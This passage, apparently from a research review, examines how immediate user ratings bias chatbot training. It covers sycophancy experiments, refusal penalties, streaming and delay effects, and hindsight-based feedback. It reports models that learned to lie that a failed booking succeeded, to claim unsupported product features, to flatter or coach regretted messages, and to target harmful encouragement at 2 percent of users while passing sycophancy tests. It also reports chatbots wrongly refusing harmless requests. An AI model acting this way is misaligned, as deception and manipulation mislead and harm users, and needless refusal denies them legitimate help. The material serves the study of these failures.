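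Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the model toward replies whose high reward-model scores were unreliable. They don't say that farewells or any of the other three patterns caused it. Version 12 therefore shows that over-optimizing an imperfect score can make a product worse, but it doesn't show how much harm biased thumbs ratings would do. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

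Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because chatbots also imitate the conversation they are continuing. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The tone of earlier turns could affect a chatbot in the same way, even if the reward model ignored it.

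### What Claude users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared Claude users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with signs that the conversations may have harmed those users. They analyzed more than 500,000 interactions rated between late 2024 and late 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and judge whether each one could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

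A model rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming that a string of coincidences proves a conspiracy against them. It could distort value judgments by declaring the user's partner toxic, and actions by writing every message in a romance for the user to send word for word. On conversations that people had also labeled, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

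Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The same pattern appeared within every subject area, so it didn't arise simply because these risks are most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which people may rate more generously than coding help.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened, and their ratings depended on the kind of harm. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

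These users had seen what happened after they sent the message, so they rated partly in hindsight. Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy had not found out that anything was wrong. This difference fits the idea that people rate advice lower once they know it has gone badly. But the researchers identified regretted actions partly from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The low ratings are therefore partly a result of how the researchers defined regretted actions. They also compared different people, not the same person's ratings before and after the outcome.

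Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks Claude to confirm a suspicion might have given a thumbs-up to a kind, well-argued reply that questioned it. The analysis also treats each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked or disliked. A user might have liked a practical suggestion at the end and hardly noticed the flattery in the middle.

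A selection effect could also explain some of the difference. People who want confirmation and get it may be unusually keen to press thumbs-up, while those put off by the flattery may close the chat without rating it. This would make *r*₁/*r*₀ in the selection formula higher in these conversations than elsewhere, and the positive share would rise even if no more users were satisfied. The thumbs data can't rule this out, because they don't include unrated conversations.

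The mix of people who rate can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Shifts between subject areas don't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the subjects where such risks were most common. The increase roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the researchers doubt that the new models alone caused it.

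One proposed explanation for the rising share of rated conversations with a serious risk is that better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 300 complaints about simple errors and 30 conversations with a serious risk. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, 800 ratings remain, and the share with a serious risk rises from 3 to 3.75 percent even though there are still only 30 such conversations. The share may also have risen because more vulnerable users started to leave ratings, or because users became more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

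### Whether a reward model learns the same preference

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude has the same preference they found in the thumbs ratings. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give a harmful kind of reply, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

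To see what the reward model favors, the researchers then picked its highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates. Suppose half of all replies are harmful and there are four candidates. If the model always scores harmless replies higher, the chosen reply will be harmful only when all four are, or about 6 percent of the time. If it always scores harmful replies higher, the figure is about 94 percent, and if its scores are unrelated to harm, 50 percent.

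Using the reward model to choose from more candidates did not change the share of harmful replies much. Developers had trained this model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply reproduce the pattern in the thumbs ratings. But it also did little to correct a chatbot that gave harmful replies.

The test could have missed a real preference because the model that judged the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified the same advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best". Random mistakes like this make any reward model's preferences look weaker than they are. The prompts were also artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

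### Ratings after a refusal

Refusals are the clearest case of conflict between a user and a chatbot, and there is unusually direct evidence of how people rate them. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, where a user asks a question, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch trained a language model on 3,500 hand-labeled replies to sort the answers into types, and it was right about 88 percent of the time.

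| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When an ethical refusal competed with an ordinary answer, it won only 4 percent of the time. Adding a warning didn't hurt a response's chances if the model still answered the question. Voters penalized refusals less when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as unsafe, and when the refusal was longer and addressed what the user had asked.

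If a company left out the ties and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these totals, ethical refusals would score about 1.9 points lower than the replies they competed with. That large penalty would teach a model to refuse less often, even where refusing is right. Meta's character team had more reason to want fewer refusals, because some early versions of its chatbot wrongly refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests from ordinary users. The team cut that to below 5 percent.

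Both answers in a vote reply to the same prompt at the same moment, so the user's mood and the topic can't explain why one beat the other. However, the model that refused may have been worse in other ways too. Many people visit Chatbot Arena to test models, some with deliberately provocative prompts, and may have no use for the answer. They vote right away, so the votes can't show whether anyone was later glad that the model refused.

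Liu and colleagues, who studied typed feedback, got a different result from Pasch. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of the chatbots' answers in both collections, and they were about as common before complaints as before praise or ordinary messages. A selection effect may explain the difference. A Chatbot Arena user can vote against a refusal without writing anything more, but typed feedback exists only if the user continues the conversation.

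Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records from WildChat and LMSYS to compare how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers one that is almost identical, which creates a natural experiment. In 7 of 13 precisely measured combinations of model and user group, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six.

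Suppose 600 of 1,000 users would normally write again, but only 430 do after a refusal. A pop-up that appears after the chatbot's second message, as Quickchat AI's does, then misses 170 people it would otherwise have reached. If the refusal annoyed those people most, the ratings will be too positive. Thumb buttons under the refusal skew ratings the other way, because angry users can press them before leaving.

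A simple comparison would exaggerate how much refusals discourage users from writing again, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot replies. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Pasch's overall win rates may have a similar flaw, though the head-to-head votes avoid much of it because both models responded to the same prompt.

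Users who keep writing aren't necessarily satisfied, either. In one group of WildChat users, refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to make another message more likely, although the estimate was very uncertain. When these users wrote again after a refusal, 78 percent of their messages repeated the request or pushed it further. A reward model trained to predict whether users write again, like the one Meta used, could count such persistence as a success.

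In ordinary records, refusals usually follow particular kinds of requests, so controlled experiments help check whether the refusals themselves lower ratings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated direct refusals far below full answers. The type of response explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the chatbot's behavior, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1 percent. People seem to dislike blunt refusals almost regardless of whether the request was innocent.

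Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals unrelated to ethics. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, some refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers came in between, even though participants recognized them as less accurate. A short explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. A reward model trained on such ratings would score a confident guess higher than an admission that the chatbot can't answer.

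Participants did not judge the chatbot's answers to be more accurate when it refused other questions. But they were rating prepared answers to general-knowledge questions that someone else had chosen. They lost nothing when the chatbot refused, so they felt little anger that could affect how they rated the next answer.

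## Experiments on conflict, distress and waiting in AI use

In some experiments, people discuss a problem of their own with a chatbot before they rate it, so the answer matters to them. Other evidence comes from a live service where a software flaw or a busy server changed how quickly answers appeared.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it for eight rounds with a modified version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants rated the chatbot right after the conversation.

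In another experiment, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single chatbot reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The table shows how much higher or lower the averages were with the affirming reply than with the disapproving one.

| Measure | Own conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, one reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in having been right | +25% | +62% |
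| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | −28% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In the live chats, participants rated the affirming chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one's on a seven-point scale. Based on the margin of error, this difference is about a third of a standard deviation, or twice the effect of mood in the large replications of the life-satisfaction experiments. A randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the disapproving one about 59 percent of the time.

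Participants don't seem to have noticed the flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), they called both versions objective at the same rate, perhaps because the AI rarely told users they were "right" and usually supported them in neutral, academic language.

People rated the chatbot after the conversation had already changed their view of the quarrel. Those who had talked to the affirming version were more convinced that they had been right, which may have made its advice look more accurate. A rating collected at that point is therefore a poor check on the advice.

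Everyone in the experiment gave ratings at the same point, so the experiment can't show whether asking at another time would have changed the result. The quarrels were also over. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress. Someone who is still furious might value agreement more than these participants did.

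The study had no neutral chatbot, which makes the results harder to interpret. People may have rated the affirming version higher because they enjoyed the agreement or because they disliked being told off by the other one.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation to three unlabeled chatbots in random order and had a short conversation with each. One chatbot agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with about a third if people had no preference.

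Those who chose the agreeable chatbot often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot got higher ratings than the neutral one for understanding, recognition of the user's strengths and certainty about what to do next, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

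The wording of a feedback request could therefore determine whether flattery raises a chatbot's ratings. "Did you feel understood?" would favor the agreeable chatbot, while "Did you get practical advice?" might show no difference. A thumb button leaves users to decide what they are rating. Even asking whether a conversation was "helpful" may not separate feeling understood from getting practical advice, because participants in a longer trial also rated conversations with the agreeable chatbot as more helpful.

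That trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Most of them had up to twelve conversations with one of the three chatbots and answered questions after each, while a control group used none. The agreeable chatbot kept its lead throughout, and people who used it felt increasingly understood. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that looked only at the ratings after each conversation would have considered the agreeable chatbot a success.

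Another of the team's experiments, with 1,099 people, suggests that the disapproving chatbot caused part of the effect on people's judgment in Cheng and colleagues' study. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person than those who had talked to the neutral one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as thinking you were right.

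### When agreement becomes too obvious

More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies at five levels of support: critical, neutral, affirmative (polite and mildly supportive), sycophantic (openly taking the user's side and praising them) and hyper-sycophantic (glorifying the user's point of view).

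Participants trusted the AI most, and saw it as most competent, when its replies were neutral or affirmative. Both ratings were already lower for sycophantic replies, before the flattery became extreme. Warmth ratings mostly followed the same pattern, but in conflicts about personal relationships they rose again at the highest level of flattery. People may take effusive support as a sign of affection when their feelings are hurt, even if they wouldn't trust the same reply about a dispute at work.

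These results differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies compared flattery with different kinds of reply. Critical replies also did poorly in Yu and Rau's study, so people could prefer mild support to flattery and still prefer flattery to disapproval, the only alternative Cheng and colleagues tested. But this can't explain why most of the 500 people who tried three chatbots preferred the agreeable one to the neutral one.

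The other likely reason is that Yu and Rau's participants had more cause to notice the flattery. They saw replies with different amounts of praise and, alongside the questions about trust, answered six questions about each reply, including whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". These six questions may have lowered the ratings by making people think about flattery, as in the surveys where an earlier question changed a later answer.

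People may also be more critical of praise for a character in a story's conflict than of praise for themselves in their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because flattery also raised ratings in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts.

Together, the experiments suggest that agreement raises immediate ratings as long as users don't recognize it as flattery. Training on those ratings would favor subtle agreement over open praise, and subtle agreement is harder for users and companies to detect. This fits the thumbs data from Claude, in which users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

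None of these experiments compared people in the middle of a quarrel with people who had calmed down. They support the idea that agreeableness raises ratings, but the idea that anger strengthens this effect is still a guess.

### Ratings after a breakup

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot called *overit* on adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. The study randomly assigned 121 people to a session with the chatbot and 133 to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the user question it.

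People who completed the survey after the session rated their willingness to recommend the chatbot at 7.9 out of ten on average, and its empathy at 6.3 out of seven. The control group gave the app 5.8 for recommendation, but this is a weak comparison because they had used the app only to answer questions.

| Stage | Chatbot group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Began the trial | 121 | 133 |
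| Completed the survey on the first day | 94 (78%) | 109 (82%) |
| Completed the seven-day follow-up | 79 (65%) | 92 (69%) |

The 27 people missing from the chatbot group's first survey could include some who disliked the conversation and left early. If all 27 had responded and given an average recommendation of 5, the average for the whole group would be about 7.3 instead of 7.9. Missing ratings could skew the average far more for a product that collects ratings from 1 percent of its users, without the payments and reminders that encourage people to finish a trial.

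The follow-up suggests that the high ratings reflected more than a pleasant conversation. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the control group, on a scale from 16 to 64. However, the chatbot group had also seen a personal "recovery score" before the conversation, and the control group had no conversation, so the difference may not be due to the chatbot's method. Menzel and colleagues don't report whether the people who gave the highest ratings improved the most.

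The trial also doesn't show whether people still liked the chatbot a week later. According to the appendix, 55.7 percent of the chatbot group and 22.8 percent of the control group reported at follow-up that they had had a sudden insight about their breakup. One passage in the paper seems to present these figures as evidence about recommendations.

Users rated the chatbot highly even though it questioned what they believed about themselves. Some found its directness uncomfortable, but others valued it. People in distress can evidently appreciate being challenged if the challenge comes with enough sympathy. But the trial did not include a version that simply agreed with users, which might have scored even higher.

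The participants had broken up with their partners almost 18 months earlier on average, and about a third were already in a new relationship. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence about someone who turns to a chatbot on the night of a breakup. As with the crisis lines, the most distressed people may also be the least likely to fill in a survey.

The trial measured each person's distress shortly before the conversation, so the data could be used to check whether more distressed people gave different ratings, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. A difference wouldn't prove that distress caused it, because the most distressed participants may also have had harder breakups and different conversations.

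### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. An unplanned experiment on a French website shows that streaming can strongly affect how people judge the text.

Visitors to compar:IA, a public website developed inside the French government, send a prompt to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. They can also rate individual answers with thumb buttons. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the site combines the votes and thumbs in a public ranking of models, using the Bradley–Terry model. Visitors don't need an account and aren't paid.

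In March 2026 the site began reusing some answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between having it write a new answer and replaying a stored one. The developers meant the replays to look like streaming, but a software bug removed most of the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this lottery to measure the effect of replaying an answer. The table compares replayed answers with new ones from the same model to the same prompt. A decisive vote picks a winner instead of declaring a tie.

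| Outcome | Effect of a replay |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of winning a decisive vote | −25.8 percentage points |
| Voter called the answer complete | −21.0 points |
| Voter called the answer superficial | +12.7 points |
| Voter called the answer incorrect | +8.0 points |
| Chance that the visitor voted at all | No detectable change |

New and replayed answers to the same prompt can differ in wording, so the researchers also looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, the same text won 57 percent of these votes when streamed and 29 percent when replayed. Voters also judged the same texts less complete and more superficial, and more often called them incorrect, when they appeared all at once.

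This second comparison isn't fully random, because the site can replay a text only after streaming it, and the site's visitors may change in between. But the median gap was less than an hour, and the lottery itself gave a similar result. Together, the two comparisons leave little doubt that the display changed the votes.

Appearing faster doesn't make an answer incorrect, so to the extent that votes are supposed to measure the quality of the text, the penalty is an attribution error. A selection effect is unlikely to be the main cause, since replays didn't noticeably change how many people voted, and the penalty remained large when Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in who voted.

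In the Bradley–Terry model, a drop from 57 to 29 percent corresponds to about 1.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the 1.9-point penalty for ethical refusals in the Chatbot Arena votes. If a site replayed 10 percent of one model's answers and none of its rivals', the model's overall share of decisive votes would fall by about 2.6 percentage points, which could change its place in a close ranking.

Some of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with an answer that was still being written. When both answers were new, visitors gave an answer a thumbs-up 5.6 percent of the time. That rate was 3 percentage points lower for a replay next to a new answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. Since replays were marked down even next to other replays, a chatbot that shows only one answer could have the same problem.

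Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may value an answer more when they can see work going into it, as they do when a travel website shows which airlines it is searching. Or text that appears gradually may be easier to follow, while people may skim a block that appears all at once. If the second explanation is right, voters may have understood the replayed answers less well, and their votes would be fair judgments of the reading experience but still misleading about the model's writing.

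The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The lottery covered only prompts that several people had typed identically, such as a question about the capital of France, and ten prompts accounted for 62 percent of the answers. The main result rests on 1,005 decisive votes. Chen and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which people rated the quality of the same text only slightly differently when it appeared at different speeds, and rated it highest at a pace a little faster than reading speed.

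### Slow answers

The compar:IA data also show what happens when a streamed answer takes longer than usual. Long answers and hard questions take more time, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. Chen and colleagues first worked out how long each model normally took to write an answer of a given length. They then used days when a model was slow for everyone, because a visitor's hard question couldn't have caused those delays.

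In 324,029 conversations, slowness had no detectable effect on which answer won the vote. For an answer that took twice as long as usual, the estimates are consistent with anything from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. So users may have penalized slow answers somewhat, but they didn't reward them much for seeming thoughtful.

Longer waits made visitors less likely to continue. About 23 percent normally asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was almost two minutes, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask another question than in the fastest tenth.

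When both models are slow, the vote can't measure this loss, because users can only pick one model or call a tie. A survey later in the conversation would miss some of the people who had lost patience, as it would after a refusal.

Congestion didn't change how many visitors cast a final vote, but it made them more likely to press a thumb button. When one answer was slow, the answer next to it got slightly more thumbs-up, probably because visitors could rate it while they waited. This increase is a selection effect that comes purely from timing.

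The researchers found a similar loss of follow-up messages in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat. Users normally wrote again after 39 percent of replies, and each time congestion doubled the wait, that share fell by a little over one percentage point. The effect was clear for GPT-3.5 models but not for the more advanced GPT-4 group. People who stop writing may have gotten what they needed, so the lost messages aren't a direct measure of dissatisfaction.

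Ratings of single answers may be more sensitive to delay than votes between two answers. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports that a health-coaching chatbot's replies had an average rating of 4.25 when they took under 10 seconds and 3.98 when they took over 30. Ratings also fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth. These are only correlations. The slow replies may have answered harder questions, and people whose problems remained unsolved may have stayed longer.

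The effect of a delay probably also depends on when it occurs. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people found a chatbot's answers less thoughtful when the first word appeared after two seconds than when it appeared after nine or twenty. People may take a short pause before an answer as a sign of thinking but find a slow connection partway through it annoying.

### Changing the moment of the request

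These studies varied the answer or how it appeared, and they show that a chatbot can get better ratings by agreeing with a user who has described a quarrel. They did not vary the timing of the rating request, so they don't show whether people would rate the same answer differently if asked during the quarrel, at the end of the chat or the next morning.

A limited search of recent research papers found no AI experiment that randomly assigned when users were asked for feedback. A large company could easily run one. It would need about 3,000 ratings at each of two moments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of positive ratings from 80 to 77 percent. If one user in ten responded, the company would have to ask about 60,000 people.

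Such a test would measure the total effect of timing on the ratings. A smaller experiment that paid participants and required them all to respond could help separate the state effect from the selection effect, but only if the participants cared enough about the task to be annoyed.

*Feedback by Design* (2026) describes an experiment on how people give feedback. Twenty participants did writing tasks with ChatGPT and with a version that had extra feedback tools. The experiment varied the tools but not when participants used them.

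*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, comes closer. Participants answer 30 multiple-choice questions and after each one see an AI answer that agrees or disagrees with theirs and is either correct or incorrect. They rate the AI answers both before and after a "revelation", presumably of the correct answers. This would show how new information changes a rating, but not necessarily how calming down changes it, since either can happen without the other.

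## Immediate ratings, later ratings and what models learn from them

When users rate advice before they know how it turns out, the chatbot has just had a chance to influence what they expect.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the problem into a formula. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution". Let *U*(*s*) be the value to the user of everything that follows from acting on the advice in that state, with later results counting for less. Then, in simplified form,

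$$\text{foresight value}=\sum_s b(s)\,U(s)\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight value}=\sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

Both values are averages of how well things could turn out, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The foresight value uses *b*, the user's beliefs after the chat. The hindsight value uses *w*, the probabilities from a world model, which predicts what happens once the user has acted.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, the product data don't list the resolution of the cheapest one, and 30 percent of such televisions have 8K. Buying the television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that the television has 8K, and the shopper becomes 95 percent sure that it does and buys it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot says that the resolution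 is unknown and the shopper buys nothing, both values are 0. Training on immediate ratings would therefore favor the unfounded claim, while training on hindsight ratings would favor saying that the resolution is unknown.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice just to collect their ratings would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a world model generates the result, and an evaluator rates the service only afterwards. The developers can leave the chat out of the world model's input. The chatbot can then still persuade a customer to buy a television, but its claims don't affect whether the simulated television has 8K resolution, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its rating.

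Hindsight simulation removes the incentive to mislead users about outcomes even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't change the simulated outcome. But the chatbot still influences what the user chooses, so the world model's mistakes can affect training. If a world model overrated expensive restaurants, for example, training would reward a chatbot for steering people to them.

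### Training on the two kinds of rating

The researchers tested the method in three simulated services: an online shop, a restaurant guide and an adviser on online courses. A customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, picks one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all of this information, but the customer has to ask for it.

Their measure of true utility is −1 if the customer picks something that lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer picks nothing. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,200 would score 0.8.

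Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbot. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes, and judged which of two shops had given better service. The training used no human ratings.

In the online shop, training Llama-2 on immediate feedback raised the simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. At least 71 percent of customers must therefore have bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Results in the restaurant and course settings followed the same pattern. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model, which predicted them less accurately, true utility was still 0.12.

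To check the simulated customers against real people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The larger model agreed with the majority on all ten pairs. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75 percent of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about once in 18 attempts.

They then had 200 people shop with trained versions of Llama-3. Each person got one shopping task and was randomly assigned one of two chatbots. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and the chatbot answered with replies it had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

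| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that ran an A/B test with a survey at the end of each chat would have judged the two chatbots equally good. One had misled many of its customers, who rated it as highly as the other until they found out.

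Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but not for the other chatbot. How well immediate ratings track true utility therefore depends partly on how honest the chatbot is, and training on immediate ratings can change its honesty. A company could check that its ratings match outcomes, train on them, and end up with a model whose ratings no longer match outcomes.

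The study's conditions were nearly ideal for hindsight. The whole session took about five minutes, so nobody had time to forget the conversation. Buyers learned the one fact that mattered without having to notice it themselves, and they may also have guessed that the researchers expected the second rating to reflect it. Because customers could only pick from a few set questions, nobody argued with the chatbot. The experiment is strong evidence that people can't detect this kind of deception when they first rate a chat, but weaker evidence about how users would rate it a week after a real purchase.

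### Two days and two weeks later

Few studies have followed real users for longer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ends, and again when they open an email that seems related. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a trip might get the second request, with a copy of the original conversation, when they open a booking confirmation.

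Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. Accuracy and clarity ratings also mostly fell when they changed, while relevance ratings moved in both directions.

The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five kinds of rating tested, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been about 23 percent. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about conversations involving quarrels or distress.

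The interviews better explain why people changed their minds. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy on ChatGPT's authority, "100%, because I was sure of the source", and then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another hadn't seen any outcome but gave a higher rating after checking the answer against several research papers and thinking about it. A later rating can differ from an immediate one because of what happened, what the user looked up, or more time to think, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

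In a larger trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals in one of three ways. One group talked for about 22 minutes to Leon, a career coach based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and a control group only typed in their goals. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the system, right after the session and again about two weeks later.

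The table shows Leon's lead over the other groups in standard deviations.

| Measure | Lead over control | Lead over written questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation, same day | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Recommendation, two weeks later | 0.32 | Not significant |
| Progress on goals after two weeks | 0.33 | 0.08 (not significant) |

Leon's early ratings made it look much better than the written questions, but its users made hardly any more progress. By the second rating, its lead over the control group had shrunk to about the same size as its lead in progress. People may have come to judge the system by its results, but the match could be a coincidence, and participants reported their own progress at about the same time as they gave the second rating. The researchers had also not planned in advance to compare recommendation scores.

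Dropout can't explain why the lead shrank, because the scores at both times come from the same 323 people. A fall in Leon's scores can't fully explain it either, because the average across all three groups rose slightly, from 5.68 to 5.94. If the average for the written-questions group lay between the other two, the control group's score must have risen from 4.7 to between 5.4 and 5.7, while Leon's fell from 6.8 to between 6.2 and 6.5. In that case, at least half of the change came from higher scores for a plain form that only recorded people's goals.

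One explanation is that a pleasant conversation is most noticeable right after it ends, while the value of a boring but useful exercise only becomes clear later. Another is that the follow-up helped by reminding people of goals they had forgotten. Either way, the early ratings were too low for the plain form and too high for the chatbot. A model trained on them would learn to be more entertaining than it needs to be.

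Immediate recommendations still somewhat predicted progress two weeks later, with a correlation of 0.30, the highest the trial reports for any measure from the first session. Schimpf and colleagues don't report how the later recommendations correlated with progress, so the trial can't show which rating predicted it better.

### Training on simulated thumbs

An earlier experiment shows that a model may learn to manipulate or deceive users when it learns only from what they think at the time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, then used the new version in the next round.

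In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real customer would discover at the airport that they had no booking, long after giving a thumbs-up. In other settings, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views or to encourage users who wanted to take drugs.

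These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, even though the models had already had ordinary safety training. In that first set of experiments, every simulated user rewarded the behaviors. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This model showed no problems on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

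An average rating can completely hide this kind of harm. If a chatbot serves 98 percent of users well and harms the other 2 percent in ways that earn a thumbs-up, its immediate ratings from both groups will look excellent. Only later ratings from the people it harmed could reveal the problem, and only if the company looked at them separately.

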